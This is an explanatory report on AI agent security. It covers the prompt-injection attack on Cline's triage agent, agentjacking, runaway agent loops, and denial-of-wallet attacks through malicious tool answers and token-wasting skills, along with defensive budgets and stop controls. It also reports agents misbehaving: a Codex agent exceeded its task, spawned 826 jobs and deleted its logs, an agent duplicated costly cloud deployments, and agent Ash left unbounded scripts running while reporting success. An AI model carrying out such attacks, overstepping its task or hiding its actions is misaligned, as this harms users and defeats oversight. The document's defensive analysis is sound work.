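The Next Web points out that support tickets and documentation carry the same risk. It mentions a separate test in which researchers got an email agent to leak cloud keys by sending it a phishing message.

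### The project's credentials and the developer's

Agentjacking directly attacks an agent that acts with a user's identity, while the Cline attacker used the project's credentials. In agentjacking, the malicious code runs on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions, so it can look for cloud keys, repository tokens and anything else stored there. Cline's triage agent had no maintainer's personal login, and the stolen token belonged to the release process. But the tampered Cline update ran with the permissions of each user who installed it, so one project credential gave the attacker access to many users' machines.

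The difference affects how people can detect and repair the damage. StepSecurity noticed the Cline release because the wrong account had published it. A command that Dana's agent runs on her laptop comes from her own account, like her legitimate ones. Cline could have ended the attacker's access by revoking one token, but Dana would have to work out which of her credentials the program had found and replace each one.

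Cline's triage agent had its own identity with narrow GitHub permissions, but the attacker bypassed them through a cache, because nobody had thought of access to it as a permission.

### Where one change would have been enough

A single change at any of seven points would have broken the Cline chain. The last column lists what an attacker could still have done.

| Step | Change | Remaining risk |
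|---|---|---|
| A stranger's issue starts the agent | Let only people with write access start it | A maintainer could start it on a hostile issue |
| Claude installs the package | Remove the shell and file-editing tools | Misleading labels or replies on issues |
| The attacker poisons the cache | Stop release workflows from loading it | Theft of the triage job's Anthropic key |
| The nightly run exposes release credentials | Publish nightly versions under a separate publisher and package | A tampered nightly version |
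| The npm token survives the cleanup | Test whether the exposed token still works | Misuse before the cleanup |
| npm accepts a release from outside the pipeline | Accept releases only from the project's pipeline | A tampered release from inside a poisoned run |
| Users install the new version | Wait two days before installing any new release | Tampering that nobody notices within two days |

Khan recommended the changes to the tools, the cache and the nightly credentials. Cline has since removed the triage workflow, stopped using caches in release workflows, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with proof that a release came from its own pipeline. The two-day wait, which is the default in a StepSecurity product, would have worked here because Cline replaced the bad version within eight hours.

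The table omits keeping the issue title out of the prompt because that would have achieved little. Claude had to read the issue to triage it, so the attacker could have put the same instructions in the body. Cline required a maintainer to approve production releases, but only in its own release workflow, and the attacker used the token to publish directly to npm. Cline received Khan's report 27 days before the attack, and reading it would have been the simplest remedy.

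Agentjacking can be stopped at fewer points. Sentry can't make the key private without losing crash reports from browsers, so the first reliable chance to stop the attack is when the agent tries to run the command. Asking for approval helps if the developer reads the request, but a developer who is fixing a bug can easily approve a diagnostic package. In an unattended pipeline, nobody is there to approve the command, so the software would have to block it.

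Tenet Security's free settings for Cursor and Claude Code instead rely mainly on a list of permitted network addresses. Forkast reports that the list is meant to block both the malicious package and the theft of data. The test package, though, came from npm's public registry, which many developers need for ordinary work. If Dana's list included the registry, the package could still reach her laptop and run, but it couldn't send her credentials to a server that wasn't on the list.

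## How agents fall into runaway loops

Dana's assistant can start a runaway loop just by doing the job she gave it, because it keeps running as long as the model keeps calling tools.

### Loops whose length the code does not fix

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, call this failure an infinite agentic loop. They define it as a flaw in a program that contains a feedback path, where the result of a step leads back to the same step, with no effective limit on that path. The path must also be able to repeatedly trigger costly actions, or actions that keep adding to stored data such as the conversation history.

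The word "infinite" is a little misleading because the definition describes a flaw that permits endless repetition, and a program can have that flaw for years while every run ends after a few rounds. A runaway loop occurs only when such a program keeps repeating.

An ordinary program uses a loop to repeat a step, such as renaming each of 200 files. If the loop never ends, the cause is usually a mistake that a programmer can find in the code, such as a counter that never increases. Whether an agent loop continues depends on the model's output, a tool's result or another agent's reply, which nobody can determine from the code in advance. An ordinary program can also get stuck waiting for a server that never responds, but that mostly wastes one computer's time, while each round of an agent loop can send an email, add to a bill and lengthen the next prompt.

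This also explains why a flawed agent can pass its tests. Suppose each round has an independent chance s of ending the loop. The chance that the loop runs past n rounds is then:

(1 − s)^n

If each round has a 50% chance of ending the loop, the chance of running past 20 rounds is about one in a million, so a developer will probably never see a long run. But if a tool breaks in a way that no output from the model can fix, each round's chance of ending the loop falls to zero, and the same code never stops.

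Real rounds aren't independent either, because failed attempts stay in the context and can influence the next one. *Agents of Chaos*, a study by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues of agents running in a live environment, cites earlier research showing that language models can fall into self-reinforcing repetition. Newer models do this less, but the problem has reappeared in other forms in models that reason at length.

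### How the loops arise

Many programs need the model's answer in a fixed format so that other code can use it. When that code can't read, or parse, the answer, the obvious response is to ask again. LiteRAG, one of the projects Hou and colleagues examined, asks a model for a plan and repeats the request until it gets one it can use. The code ignores parsing errors and calls the model again, with no retry limit or timeout. If the model kept making the same formatting mistake, the program would keep running.

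A failed tool can also cause a runaway loop. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. A financial-services company had an agent that corrected anomalies in its accounting ledger. When the agent found a corrupted entry, the tool it called to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the entry. It made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour and disrupted live business transactions. No attacker was involved. The agent averaged more than four calls a second, so it was probably making many at once, and its owners had little time to react.

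An agent can get stuck in a loop even when every tool call succeeds, if the model keeps making new calls. In the project bisheng, an outer loop continues for as long as the model's output ends in a tool call. When the model calls web search, the code adds the call and a matching tool message to the conversation and queries the model again. The code's exit command ends only an inner loop that goes through the tool calls in a single output. The outer loop stops only when the model stops calling tools.

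Two agents can also get stuck in a loop by replying to each other. Suppose Dana's assistant thanks a supplier's automated assistant for a price list, and the supplier's assistant asks whether she needs anything else. Dana's assistant answers politely, and the exchange continues because neither assistant has a record that the business is finished. Each message is a reasonable reply to the one before it, so someone checking a single step would find nothing wrong.

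An agent can have the same exchange with itself if it reads its own messages as new input. Dana's morning mail run might email her a summary. If the assistant also answers unread mail, it could reply to its own summary, which would put another unread message in the inbox.

A workflow triggers itself when its output is the kind of event that starts it. Dana's assistant investigates every new problem report on her team's repository. If it finds a second fault while investigating the first, it might file a report about that too, which would start another run. The loop could end when the assistant found no more faults, but a model can nearly always find something else to mention.

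Software could prevent the last two loops by ignoring anything the agent had sent or filed. This is easier when the agent has its own account. Dana's assistant uses her email address and repository login, so the software would need another way to tell the assistant's messages from hers.

### Agents that start other agents

In the loops so far, one round follows another. An agent that can start other agents can grow much faster, because each new agent may start several more. Suppose every call leads to three new calls, and this continues for six levels below the first. The total is:

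1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 = 1,093

With b new calls per call and d levels below the first, the general formula is:

(b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1)

Two-thirds of the 1,093 calls are on the lowest level, and one more level would add 2,187. If each call takes a minute and all the calls on a level run at once, the whole tree finishes in seven minutes, while one agent making the same calls in sequence would need more than 18 hours.

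A rule that no agent may start more than three others doesn't help here, because every agent in the tree obeys it. Limiting the depth to three levels reduces the total to 40. Keeping the depth at six but letting each agent start only two others reduces it to 127.

Real agents vary in how many helpers they start, so the important quantity is m, the average number of new calls each call makes. If m is below 1, the tree of calls tends to die out, and its expected size is 1/(1 − m), or ten calls when m is 0.9. If m is above 1, the tree may keep growing until something outside it stops it. An agent that delegates slightly more often after a model update could therefore go from trees of about ten calls to trees with no natural limit.

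*OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that on July 10, 2026, a Codex agent started 826 child tasks from one prompt. The user had asked it to validate a user interface, but the agent expanded the job to include backend infrastructure, login systems, auditing and a release. Nobody had set a spending cap or an alert. The account is secondhand, and the agent reportedly deleted most of its logs, so it is hard to establish how the tasks branched. If the account is right, the agent kept adding work without needing to repeat any step, so a check for repeated steps might have missed the problem.

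### When a bound covers a loop

Most tools for building agents include limits that can stop a loop. According to Hou and colleagues, LangChain can cap an agent's iterations, LangGraph has a recursion limit and OpenAI's Agents SDK has a maximum number of turns. Developers can still leave these limits out, switch them off or attach them to the wrong part of the program, so finding one in the code is weak evidence that a loop will stop.

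A limit will stop a loop if every round counts toward it and nothing inside the loop can reset it. Hou and colleagues give the example of an agent with a turn limit inside a larger evaluation loop. Suppose one agent drafts summaries of Dana's contracts and may take at most ten turns. A second agent evaluates each draft, and if it rejects one, the program restarts the first agent with its turn counter at zero. After 200 rejections, the first agent could have taken 2,000 turns without exceeding its limit. A cap of three restarts would stop the outer loop, because restarting the drafting agent doesn't reset the restart count. The drafting agent could then run at most four times, for a total of 40 turns.

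A per-session budget fails in the same way when the loop opens new sessions. In OpenClaw, for example, scheduled tasks can run in their own sessions. If Dana's assistant may make 50 model calls per session and a schedule starts a new session every five minutes, it can make 14,400 calls in a day without any session exceeding its budget. The budget has to apply to something that lasts longer than a session, such as the task, the user or the account.

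An agent that can start other agents needs to share a single call budget with all of them. If each new agent gets a fresh copy of its parent's budget, starting more agents raises the total number of calls allowed. A timeout is stricter because it doesn't depend on counting calls, but many agents working at once can still do a lot before it expires. The timeout must also stop every agent that the first one started, or they may keep running after it has stopped.

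Even a correctly placed limit may not stop a loop. OpenAI's Agents SDK reports an error when an agent exceeds its maximum number of turns. If the surrounding program treats every error as a temporary fault, it will run the agent again each time this happens.

Telling the model to give up after five attempts may well make long loops less common, but it isn't a bound in this sense, because the model's output still determines whether the loop stops. The code in bisheng had the same weakness, since it relied on the model to stop requesting tools.

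### What IAL-Scan found

Hou and colleagues built a program called IAL-Scan to look for these flaws in source code without running it. It works in four stages:

1. IAL-Scan identifies the parts of a project that call models, run tools, start agents, update stored data or set limits. It includes connections that developers create through an agent framework, where the code may contain no visible loop.
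2. It joins these parts into a graph and finds the cycles, which are the paths that lead back to their own beginning.
3. It keeps the cycles that can repeat costly actions or keep enlarging stored data, and checks whether a bound covers each one.
4. A language model, GPT-5.5 in the main test, examines the remaining cases and removes those that look harmless.

The researchers applied IAL-Scan to 6,549 agent projects on GitHub, containing about 33 million lines of Python. The first three stages produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 reduced these to 74 alerts. Two of the researchers independently examined each alert and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, so about 92% of the alerts were correct.

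| Pattern | Confirmed failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow cycles without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter as input | 7 | 2 |
| Nested runs, delegation or evaluator feedback | 5 | 4 |

The first three patterns account for 47 of the 68 failures, but the categories overlap. For example, one case from a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA is counted under tool calls but is also a retry. When the model returns neither usable text nor a tool call, the code adds a request for "a real output" and tries again.

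LangGraph and AutoGen, two of the eight frameworks in the study, account for 45 failures. Developers using them often create a cycle by connecting steps or adding agents to a group chat, so a reviewer looking for an ordinary loop in the code might miss it. A framework that more projects use will tend to have more failures, so the totals don't show that these two are less safe than the others.

Static analysis, which examines code without running it, has trouble with indirect limits. All six false alarms involved real feedback paths that were covered by an effective limit. In one, the framework's default limit of three iterations applied even though the developer hadn't written it down. In another, a retry budget and timeouts together limited the workflow.

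IAL-Scan also missed at least seven failures. The researchers found these by having a coding agent and a simpler language-model checker search the same 264 projects, then reviewing 239 places that only these two had flagged. The true number could be higher, because the comparison covered only projects where IAL-Scan had already found a candidate and left out the other 6,285.

The results also varied between runs. The first three stages produced the same 340 candidates each time, but after the language model filtered them in the last stage, three runs retained 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. A single run could therefore miss a real failure. Codex, a general-purpose coding agent, did worse. It found 50 of the 68 failures while raising 140 alerts, and it ran out of time or hit an error in 75 projects. The researchers gave it three minutes per project, so it might have found more with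 a longer search.

### Why 47 projects is not a prevalence estimate

The 0.7% rate (47 of 6,549) comes from a sample of public Python projects that had at least one GitHub star and used one of eight frameworks. It can't be taken as the share of all agents that can fall into a runaway loop, because the sample left out private company systems and agents written in other languages. The rate also doesn't reflect how often the flawed projects run, which could range from never to thousands of times a day.

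The study counts flaws in code, not how often they cause loops. The researchers confirmed each failure by inspecting the project, which established that nothing reliable would stop the repetition. In some of the 47 projects, the model, a tool or a user's request may almost never set off a loop.

IAL-Scan can't detect an agent that stays within its programmed steps but makes no progress, unless the problem is apparent from the code's structure. It also examines only one project at a time. If Dana's assistant and the supplier's assistant answer each other all night, IAL-Scan would miss the loop because neither company's code contains all of it. It would also miss a loop that a user creates by scheduling a task or connecting a new service, because that loop isn't fully in the code either.

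The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 0.7%, depending on which agents are included and whether it measures flawed programs or actual incidents. But the study does show that the flaw exists in real projects across all eight frameworks, including some projects whose developers had a suitable limit available.

### Looping tests on live agents

Shapira and colleagues studied what agents do when someone tries to make them loop. In February 2026 they ran OpenClaw agents around the clock on isolated virtual machines, with email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and an unrestricted shell. Over two weeks, 20 researchers tried to break them. In the looping tests, someone who didn't own the agents instructed two of them, Ash and Flux, both using the open-weight model Kimi K2.5.

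The first request was to watch for changed files until nothing had changed. Ash checked for about three minutes, found no changes and stopped. The second request was a trap because Ash had to write the time of each check into the file it was monitoring, so every check would produce another change. Ash avoided looping in its own conversation by starting two background scripts, one to monitor the file and one to update it, but neither had a stopping condition. It then reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash listed wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop later, but it left both scripts running. A turn limit on Ash would not have stopped them, because they ran outside the agent's own cycle.

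In the third test, Ash contacted Flux to compare notes about their projects. Flux mistook its own Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly to compare with the supposed copy. Ash correctly identified the mistake but did not intervene. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion and ended the conversation.

In the last test, the researcher told each agent to respond to the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question, a direct instruction to keep talking. The agents talked for about an hour, then shut down the scheduled jobs that had been relaying their messages. By then they had moved from the opening question to designing a protocol for coordinating agents and had written a skill for it. Flux had also created a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

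An earlier version of the paper put the last of these conversations at nine days or more and about 60,000 tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The later version puts it at about one hour. The account of an accidental incident that inspired the tests has also been corrected. Two agents had seemed unable to stop answering each other, and their owner panicked and took Flux down. The researchers later learned that a user had kept that conversation going by prompting the agents every few messages to write more. The paper doesn't attribute the later relay to the same cause.

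With these corrections, the tests are weaker evidence for endless conversations than they first appeared, because the agents ended both of their deliberate exchanges without help. The scripts and the scheduled job are more worrying, because a brief request started processes with no planned end. Four tests on agents using one model can't show how often this happens. The setup was also unusually permissive and went against OpenClaw's advice not to give untrusted people direct access to an agent's chat channels.

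A more ordinary loop appeared while the researchers were setting up the agents. They told one agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept replying to messages it had already answered because nobody had specified when a message needed no further reply. They first had the agent devise its own way of tracking replies, then restricted it to unread mail. Dana's morning run could easily have the same fault, and the supplier would notice the repeated replies before she did.

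The relay in this study eventually stopped, but circular exchanges also occur outside OpenClaw. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier research by Cemri and colleagues that found them in seven systems for coordinating several agents.

### The $47,000 loop

The most frequently repeated story about a runaway loop comes from one engineer's account, a 2025 Medium post by Teja Kusireddy of the start-up GetOnStack. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarizes the post. GetOnStack had four LangChain agents that researched market data. One asked another for help, the second asked the first for clarification, and the exchange continued for 11 days before anyone noticed. The total cost was reportedly $47,000.

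The published weekly costs don't add up to $47,000. ZenML lists $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which come to $25,658. Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* repeats all four figures and the $47,000 total. Data Party THU's *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems* gives the same total and the same costs for the first and last weeks. The missing $21,342 might have been spent in a later week or on something other than model calls, but none of these accounts explains it.

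It is also unclear how long the loop ran. ZenML spreads the $47,000 over four weeks, while Anhaia describes an 11-day loop that ended in an invoice for the whole amount. An 11-day loop ending in the fourth week could have covered that week and part of the third, but the reported costs for those two weeks total less than $25,000. ZenML says the team found and stopped the loop in week four, but a freeCodeCamp tutorial says nobody noticed it until the invoice arrived.

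freeCodeCamp also places the loop four months after July 2025, which would be November. But GetOnStack spent six weeks rebuilding its system after the failure, and Anhaia says the news site Tech Startups picked up the story in November. The loop must therefore have ended by October at the latest.

Some retellings have added detail. Anhaia describes a verifier repeatedly asking an analyzer to clarify "section 3.2", but also notes that the Medium post mentions only "four LangChain agents" without giving their roles. Such details don't independently confirm the story, because every version depends on the same post.

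Kusireddy's post also promotes GetOnStack's platform, which has built-in spending limits, as a way to avoid such failures, and ZenML warns readers about this. The ledger case is better supported because it comes from Mandiant, which investigates security incidents for its clients, although the company involved is anonymous. Kusireddy's description of how a loop can start is still believable, since 14 of the 68 failures that Hou and colleagues confirmed were conversations between agents with no turn limit.

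## What a loop costs, how attackers cause one and what stops it

Model providers usually charge by the token for both input and output text. An agent's software sends the accumulated history with every call, so each round of a loop tends to cost more than the one before, even if the agent repeats the same action.

### The cost of a growing history

Suppose an agent starts with a prompt of P tokens, and each call leads to a tool result of T tokens that stays in the history. The first call then has P input tokens, the second has P + T, the third has P + 2T, and so on. Over N calls, the provider charges for the starting prompt N times, for the first result N − 1 times and for the second N − 2 times. It never charges for the last result, because no later call includes it. The results therefore contribute (N − 1) + (N − 2) + … + 1, or N(N − 1)/2, times T. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent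 Billable State*, give the total input as:

N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T

If Dana's assistant starts with 2,000 tokens and each result adds 5,000, ten calls use 245,000 input tokens and a hundred calls use 24.95 million. Ten times as many calls cost about 102 times as much. At an illustrative price of $1 per million input tokens, the bill rises from about 25 cents to about $25. Ten separate sessions of ten calls would cost $2.45, because each would start again at 2,000 tokens. The formula leaves out the model's own output, which also costs money and is added to the history.

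### What caching, compression and context limits change

With caching, the provider stores its processing of the beginning of a prompt and charges less when the next prompt begins the same way. If reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, Dana's hundred calls would cost about $2.94 instead of $24.95, and her ten calls about 7 cents instead of 25. The longer run would still cost 44 times as much as the shorter one. The saving also depends on how much of the input comes from the cache. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, only about 15% did when a task ran for the first time.

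Compression replaces old tool results with short summaries. Zhang and colleagues ran the same tasks with the full history, with earlier results deleted, and with ordinary software reducing earlier results to a list of facts. When each new result repeated the important facts, keeping the full history cost 21% to 36% more than the alternatives. When the agent needed facts from earlier results, it finished only 2 of 12 tasks with each of two providers if those results were deleted, but 10 and 11 if they were compressed. In the formula, compression makes T smaller for old results, but the cost still grows with the square of N unless the whole summary has a fixed maximum size.

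A context limit caps the size of each prompt. The hundredth prompt in Dana's example would contain 497,000 tokens. If her model accepted at most 200,000, the prompt would be too long by the 41st call, and the software would have to stop or shorten the history. If it shortened the history and carried on, as Codex does, the cost per call would stop rising, but the number of calls would still have no limit. Ten thousand calls averaging 100,000 tokens each would use a billion tokens.

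### How a tool's answers keep an agent working

An attacker can cause such a loop on purpose. Denial of wallet is an attack that makes the victim pay for large amounts of metered computing. Zhang and colleagues study an attacker who has taken over a remote service that the victim's agent already uses. The attacker can change the service's answers but not the user's request, the tool's description or the agent's software, and has none of the victim's credentials. If Dana's assistant used such a service to search for documents, the attack could go as follows:

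1. Dana asks for a report, and the assistant requests the first page of search results.
2. The service returns plausible partial matches, a lot of filler text, and a note that the matches continue on the next page.
3. The assistant's software adds all of this to the history. The model's context now describes an unfinished search, so the model requests the next page.
4. The provider charges for the first page again as part of the new prompt, and the service returns another incomplete answer.

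Every request looks reasonable on its own, and checking the format of the answers would find nothing wrong. An attacker can also keep the first answers small to avoid suspicion, send the agent back and forth between several tools, or ask for long analyses, which raise the cost of the model's output. In another version, each answer reports a confidence level just below the one the search supposedly needs.

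In a small test, Zhang and colleagues gave an agent a search task with three pages of results and added 400 tokens of filler to some of the answers. When only the first answer contained filler, each later call had about 400 extra input tokens. When every answer contained it, the filler accumulated, and the excess rose from 404 to 812 to 1,214 tokens. The agent completed the task in all eight sessions, so a user who saw only the final answer would have had no reason to suspect anything. Removing the filler before the next call eliminated the extra tokens.

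### Why a huge ratio can be a small bill

Zhang and colleagues ran 243 sessions with six families of models in their main experiment. In the most extreme session, the total input was 14,293 times the input of the first call. The most expensive attack session cost $3.40 at list prices, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive benign one. Of the 69 attack sessions with a known price, 51 cost more than $0.10.

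The ratio can be very large because the first call can be very small. If the first call had 100 tokens, a session with a ratio of 14,293 would use 1.4 million tokens, which would cost $1.43 at $1 per million. Dana's hundred-call loop has a lower ratio, 12,475, but uses about 17 times as many tokens because it starts with a longer prompt. Benign GPT-4o sessions also had high ratios, with a median of about 36 and one as high as 209.

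The comparison between $3.40 and $0.025 also overstates the effect of the attack, because the benign sessions had a different task. When Zhang and colleagues matched the work and limited it to four turns, the simplest attack raised the cost by 25% with one provider and 31% with the other. The attack that starts with small answers added almost nothing. Most of the damage in the main experiment came from sessions that continued for many turns. Some models stopped early. With Llama 3.3 70B, all nine runs of the simplest attack ended within two turns. Several of the models were old by 2026, so the experiment can't show how long current ones would continue.

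Still, a session could cost more than $3.40 without the researchers' caps on turns and spending. A scheduled workflow could also repeat the attack. If Dana's assistant started a $3.40 session every five minutes, it would cost about $980 a day. A company running the same workflow for 100 employees would pay about $98,000 a day. A budget would limit the bill, but the attacker could use up the budget and leave none for legitimate work.

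### Malicious tools and skills that waste tokens

If the attacker also controls how a tool is supposed to be used, each call can waste much more. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, modified MCP servers so that the agent had to submit a long, pointless sequence of numbers several times before it got its answer. The servers rejected shortened versions. In the most extreme case, a model wrote an average of 57,255 tokens per request instead of 87, or 658 times as many. The agents still usually completed the task. On one benchmark, Llama 3.3 70B submitted the numbers and completed the task in 96.2% of cases, compared with a 98.1% success rate on the unmodified servers.

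That experiment took place in a simulator. In *Clawdrain*, Dong and Lu (2026) put a similar procedure in an OpenClaw skill and tested it with three commercial models in a full installation with real billing. The median input rose to between 2.74 and 16.40 times normal. Some agents wrote a short script to produce the numbers, which reduced their output but did not prevent the repeated calls or the growing history.

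Zhou and colleagues counted output, while Dong and Lu counted input, so these results don't show that real installations are 40 times safer than simulated ones. An ordinary OpenClaw session already uses a lot of input because every prompt includes the instructions for every enabled skill. A modest percentage increase over that large normal bill can therefore cost more than a huge percentage increase over a tiny one.

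Zhang and colleagues also cite CORBA ("contagious recursive blocking attacks"), which targets groups of agents. It is meant to block the agents, so the main harm is that they become unavailable, whereas the agents in *Beyond Max Tokens* keep working but cost much more to run.

### Loops that act with the user's credentials

When an agent with Dana's logins gets stuck in a loop, the model bill may be the smallest part of the damage. Suppose her assistant orders a laptop and the shop accepts, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The assistant gets an error and orders again. Each order is a valid purchase in Dana's name, and placing ten of them takes only ten cheap model calls. Duplicate emails cost less money, but they can embarrass her and she can't recall them.

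A loop can also use up a shared quota. If Dana's mail service limited how many messages she could send in a day, a loop that reached the limit would stop her from sending any herself. Dong and Lu warn that an attack can likewise use up a model quota before the agent has finished its task.

Cloud resources are a greater financial risk because one tool call can start a server that keeps running after the agent moves on, and Dana's employer pays for it by the hour. The formula for input tokens doesn't include this cost.

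### The $6,531 AWS bill

In May 2026, an agent ran up a $6,531 bill on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, while preparing to scan a hobbyist network called DN42. Volunteers run DN42 to practice the routing techniques that connect large networks on the internet. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) gives a first-hand account from that community. On May 9, an account calling itself a "friendly AI agent" asked the administrators to register it so it could index the network. It said its user had set a deadline for the following week, when its AWS key would expire.

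According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the operator had given the agent full access to an AWS account. To scan at 20 gigabits per second, the agent chose five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors, as well as load balancers and other services. DN42 members estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job. The agent then repeatedly applied its CloudFormation template, a file that describes a set of cloud resources, creating duplicates of the whole setup. The operator noticed about a day later from the charges on their credit card.

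The plan was oversized, and repetition made it much more expensive. Even a single deployment would have been wasteful, and a check for repeated actions would have allowed it. But the operator attributed the bill to the repeated deployments, which fit the definition of a runaway loop because no effective limit stopped them. The published accounts don't establish how many deployments there were or what prompted each new one. The agent might have been retrying after errors or reapplying the template whenever it revised its plan.

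The evidence also comes mainly from one side, and the explanation for the charges is the operator's own. Kelly, who writes for Waxell, which sells controls for agents, points out that outsiders can't check the original request or the operator's message about the bill. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894, and these accounts don't show that the operator went bankrupt, despite the title of Lan Tian's post.

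### More reading means more exposure

A loop can also increase the risk of injection, because that risk grows with the number of items an agent reads. Dana's assistant would normally take 100 days to read 10,000 messages, but a loop that fetched new web pages could make it read 10,000 of them in one night.

Rereading the same item adds less risk, because a model that ignored an injected instruction once will often ignore it again. But an attacker who controls a tool's answers can word the injection differently each time the agent requests another page.

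### Limits on size, growth, turns and spending

Zhang and colleagues propose that the software running the agent check four limits before it sends a tool result back to the model. They tested strict, moderate and relaxed settings, and the table gives the moderate ones.

| Limit | Moderate setting | Legitimate work it can interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt size | 20,000 tokens per turn and 50,000 per session | Reading long documents |
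| Growth between calls | 10,000 tokens, or more than three times the first prompt if the increase exceeds 2,000 | Opening one large file |
| Tool use | 5 turns in a row, 3 calls per turn and 15 calls in total | Tasks with many steps |
| Spending | $0.10 per session | Long tasks or expensive models |

The limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks at each of the three settings. The growth limit usually acted first, and at the moderate setting it raised 2 false alarms in 1,050 benign runs. The attackers in these recordings couldn't adapt, so the researchers also constructed attacks that grew slowly enough to avoid the growth limit, and the other limits caught them. The limits stopped 23 of 25 live attack sessions, and a provider's own size limit stopped the other two.

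The harder problem is letting legitimate work finish. Dana's assistant, with its 2,000-token starting prompt and 5,000-token results, would exceed the moderate size limit on its fifth call. When Zhang and colleagues tried 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps, the moderate limit on tool use interrupted every one at the sixth turn. They then changed the rule to count a long series of calls against the agent only if its history was also growing suspiciously. The new rule interrupted none of the 60 workflows and still stopped all the recorded attacks, but they had used the same workflows to design it.

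The spending limit had a similar problem. In a test with 24 tasks, a fixed limit of $0.10 stopped nine tasks, each with nine of ten milestones complete. The owner would have paid for nearly all of the work and received no finished result. When the limit could instead rise to as much as $0.16 after separate software confirmed enough progress, the agent finished 22 tasks, compared with 13 under the fixed limit. But the larger budget alone could explain the improvement, so the test doesn't show that checking milestones helped.

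When a task's length is hard to predict, pausing at the limit and saving the work would be better than discarding it. Dana could then decide at breakfast whether to let her assistant continue. This only works if the assistant can't approve its own extension.

A turn cap firmly limits input cost only if the size of each result is also capped. With at most 20 calls and 5,000 tokens per result, Dana's assistant could use no more than 990,000 input tokens in a session. Without the cap on result size, an attacker could make each of the 20 results enormous.

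Zhang and colleagues also examined the full code of 95 public MCP projects. Only 17 had any of the four kinds of limit, and only one limited cost. The missing limits don't necessarily show neglect, because they arguably belong in the agent's own software. The maintainers of MCP's Python toolkit said so when the researchers reported the problem.

### Budgets that retries cannot renew

A budget can fail if retries, new sessions or new agents each get a fresh allowance. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives out each part of the budget only once. Before the agent starts, trusted software divides the task into a fixed set of steps. Each step gets a token budget based on how much similar legitimate work normally uses. The agent can change its approach within a step, but it can't add steps with their own budgets.

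Every model call passes through a gateway, which calculates the most tokens the call could use and reserves that amount in advance. If q is the reserved amount and c is what the call actually uses, the system relies on:

0 ≤ c ≤ q

This prevents the last call from going over the budget. Zhang and colleagues' spending limit only blocks the next call, so in one of their constructed attacks the session had already cost $0.105 when the $0.10 limit stopped it.

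If a step uses up its budget or fails, the agent can try to recover with tokens from a pool that all the steps share. The pool never refills, and the number of attempts is limited. An attacker who keeps causing errors can exhaust the pool and make the task fail, but can't make the owner pay indefinitely. The system moves to the next step only after checking the result in the business application itself, such as an order database, so the agent can't advance just by reporting that it has finished.

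Chen and colleagues report that their system limits token use while preserving the agent's performance on normal tasks. It suits a customer-service process with known steps better than Dana's assistant, which could be given almost any task. The system mainly limits model tokens, with separate limits on the number and duration of tool calls. Its threat model excludes side effects it can't observe, so an agent could stay well within its token budget and still start an expensive server.

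### Limits on cloud spending

A cap on model costs would have been a poor defense against the AWS bill, because starting a server takes very few tokens. A cloud budget tracks server spending but can react too slowly. AWS typically updates its budget information every 8 to 12 hours and warns that spending can pass a threshold before the customer gets an alert. A budget can also block new resources automatically once spending reaches the threshold, but it depends on the same delayed information.

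An account can lose thousands of dollars in that time. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month until attackers stole its access keys and ran up $14,000 in AI model charges in a single day. The cause was theft rather than a runaway loop, but a budget based on the previous day's charges would catch either one equally late.

Rules that AWS checks when it receives a request work faster. An organization can block an agent's account from starting large servers, or set a quota on how many it can run. It can also get an alert within minutes when the agent creates a server, long before the cost appears in the billing data. Kelly notes that these rules don't account for what a particular run has already spent, and recommends a separate budget for each run. Waxell sells such controls, but the reasoning is sound, since a limit on a shared account can stop everyone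 else's work. Nobody has established whether the DN42 operator had set up any alerts, so the incident doesn't show that a configured budget failed.

### Detecting repeats and making them harmless

A program can stop an agent that keeps making the same tool call with the same values. This might have caught the repeated deployments in the DN42 case. It would miss the search attack, because the agent asks for a different page each time, and an attacker can also vary the wording and length of the answers. It could also stop legitimate work, such as checking every minute whether a long test has finished. Checking whether the repeated calls have achieved anything is more useful, but the software may not be able to tell when the task is open-ended.

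Software can make some actions safe to repeat. When Dana approves an order, the software can give it a unique identifier and send the same identifier with every retry. A shop that supports this recognizes the second request and returns the original confirmation without creating another order. The software has to create the identifier because a model might generate a new one for each attempt, and the shop would then treat each retry as a new order. Similarly, if every deployment in the DN42 case had referred to one named set of resources, applying the template again could have updated that set instead of copying it.

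This protects against duplicates but doesn't end the loop, so the owner still pays for the model calls. It also fails if the agent decides it needs a second laptop, because the software would treat that as a new order with a new identifier.

### An external stop

The last resort is a control outside the model that lets a person or a monitoring program halt the agent. Like a timeout, it has to stop everything the agent has started, including pending tool calls, scheduled runs and background scripts such as the two that the OpenClaw agent Ash left running.

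Someone also has to notice the problem in time. The DN42 operator shut the agent down after about a day, when the charges had already reached the credit card. Stopping an agent or revoking its key keeps it from creating more resources but doesn't remove the ones it already created. The operator would still have had to find and delete every copy of the servers to stop paying for them.

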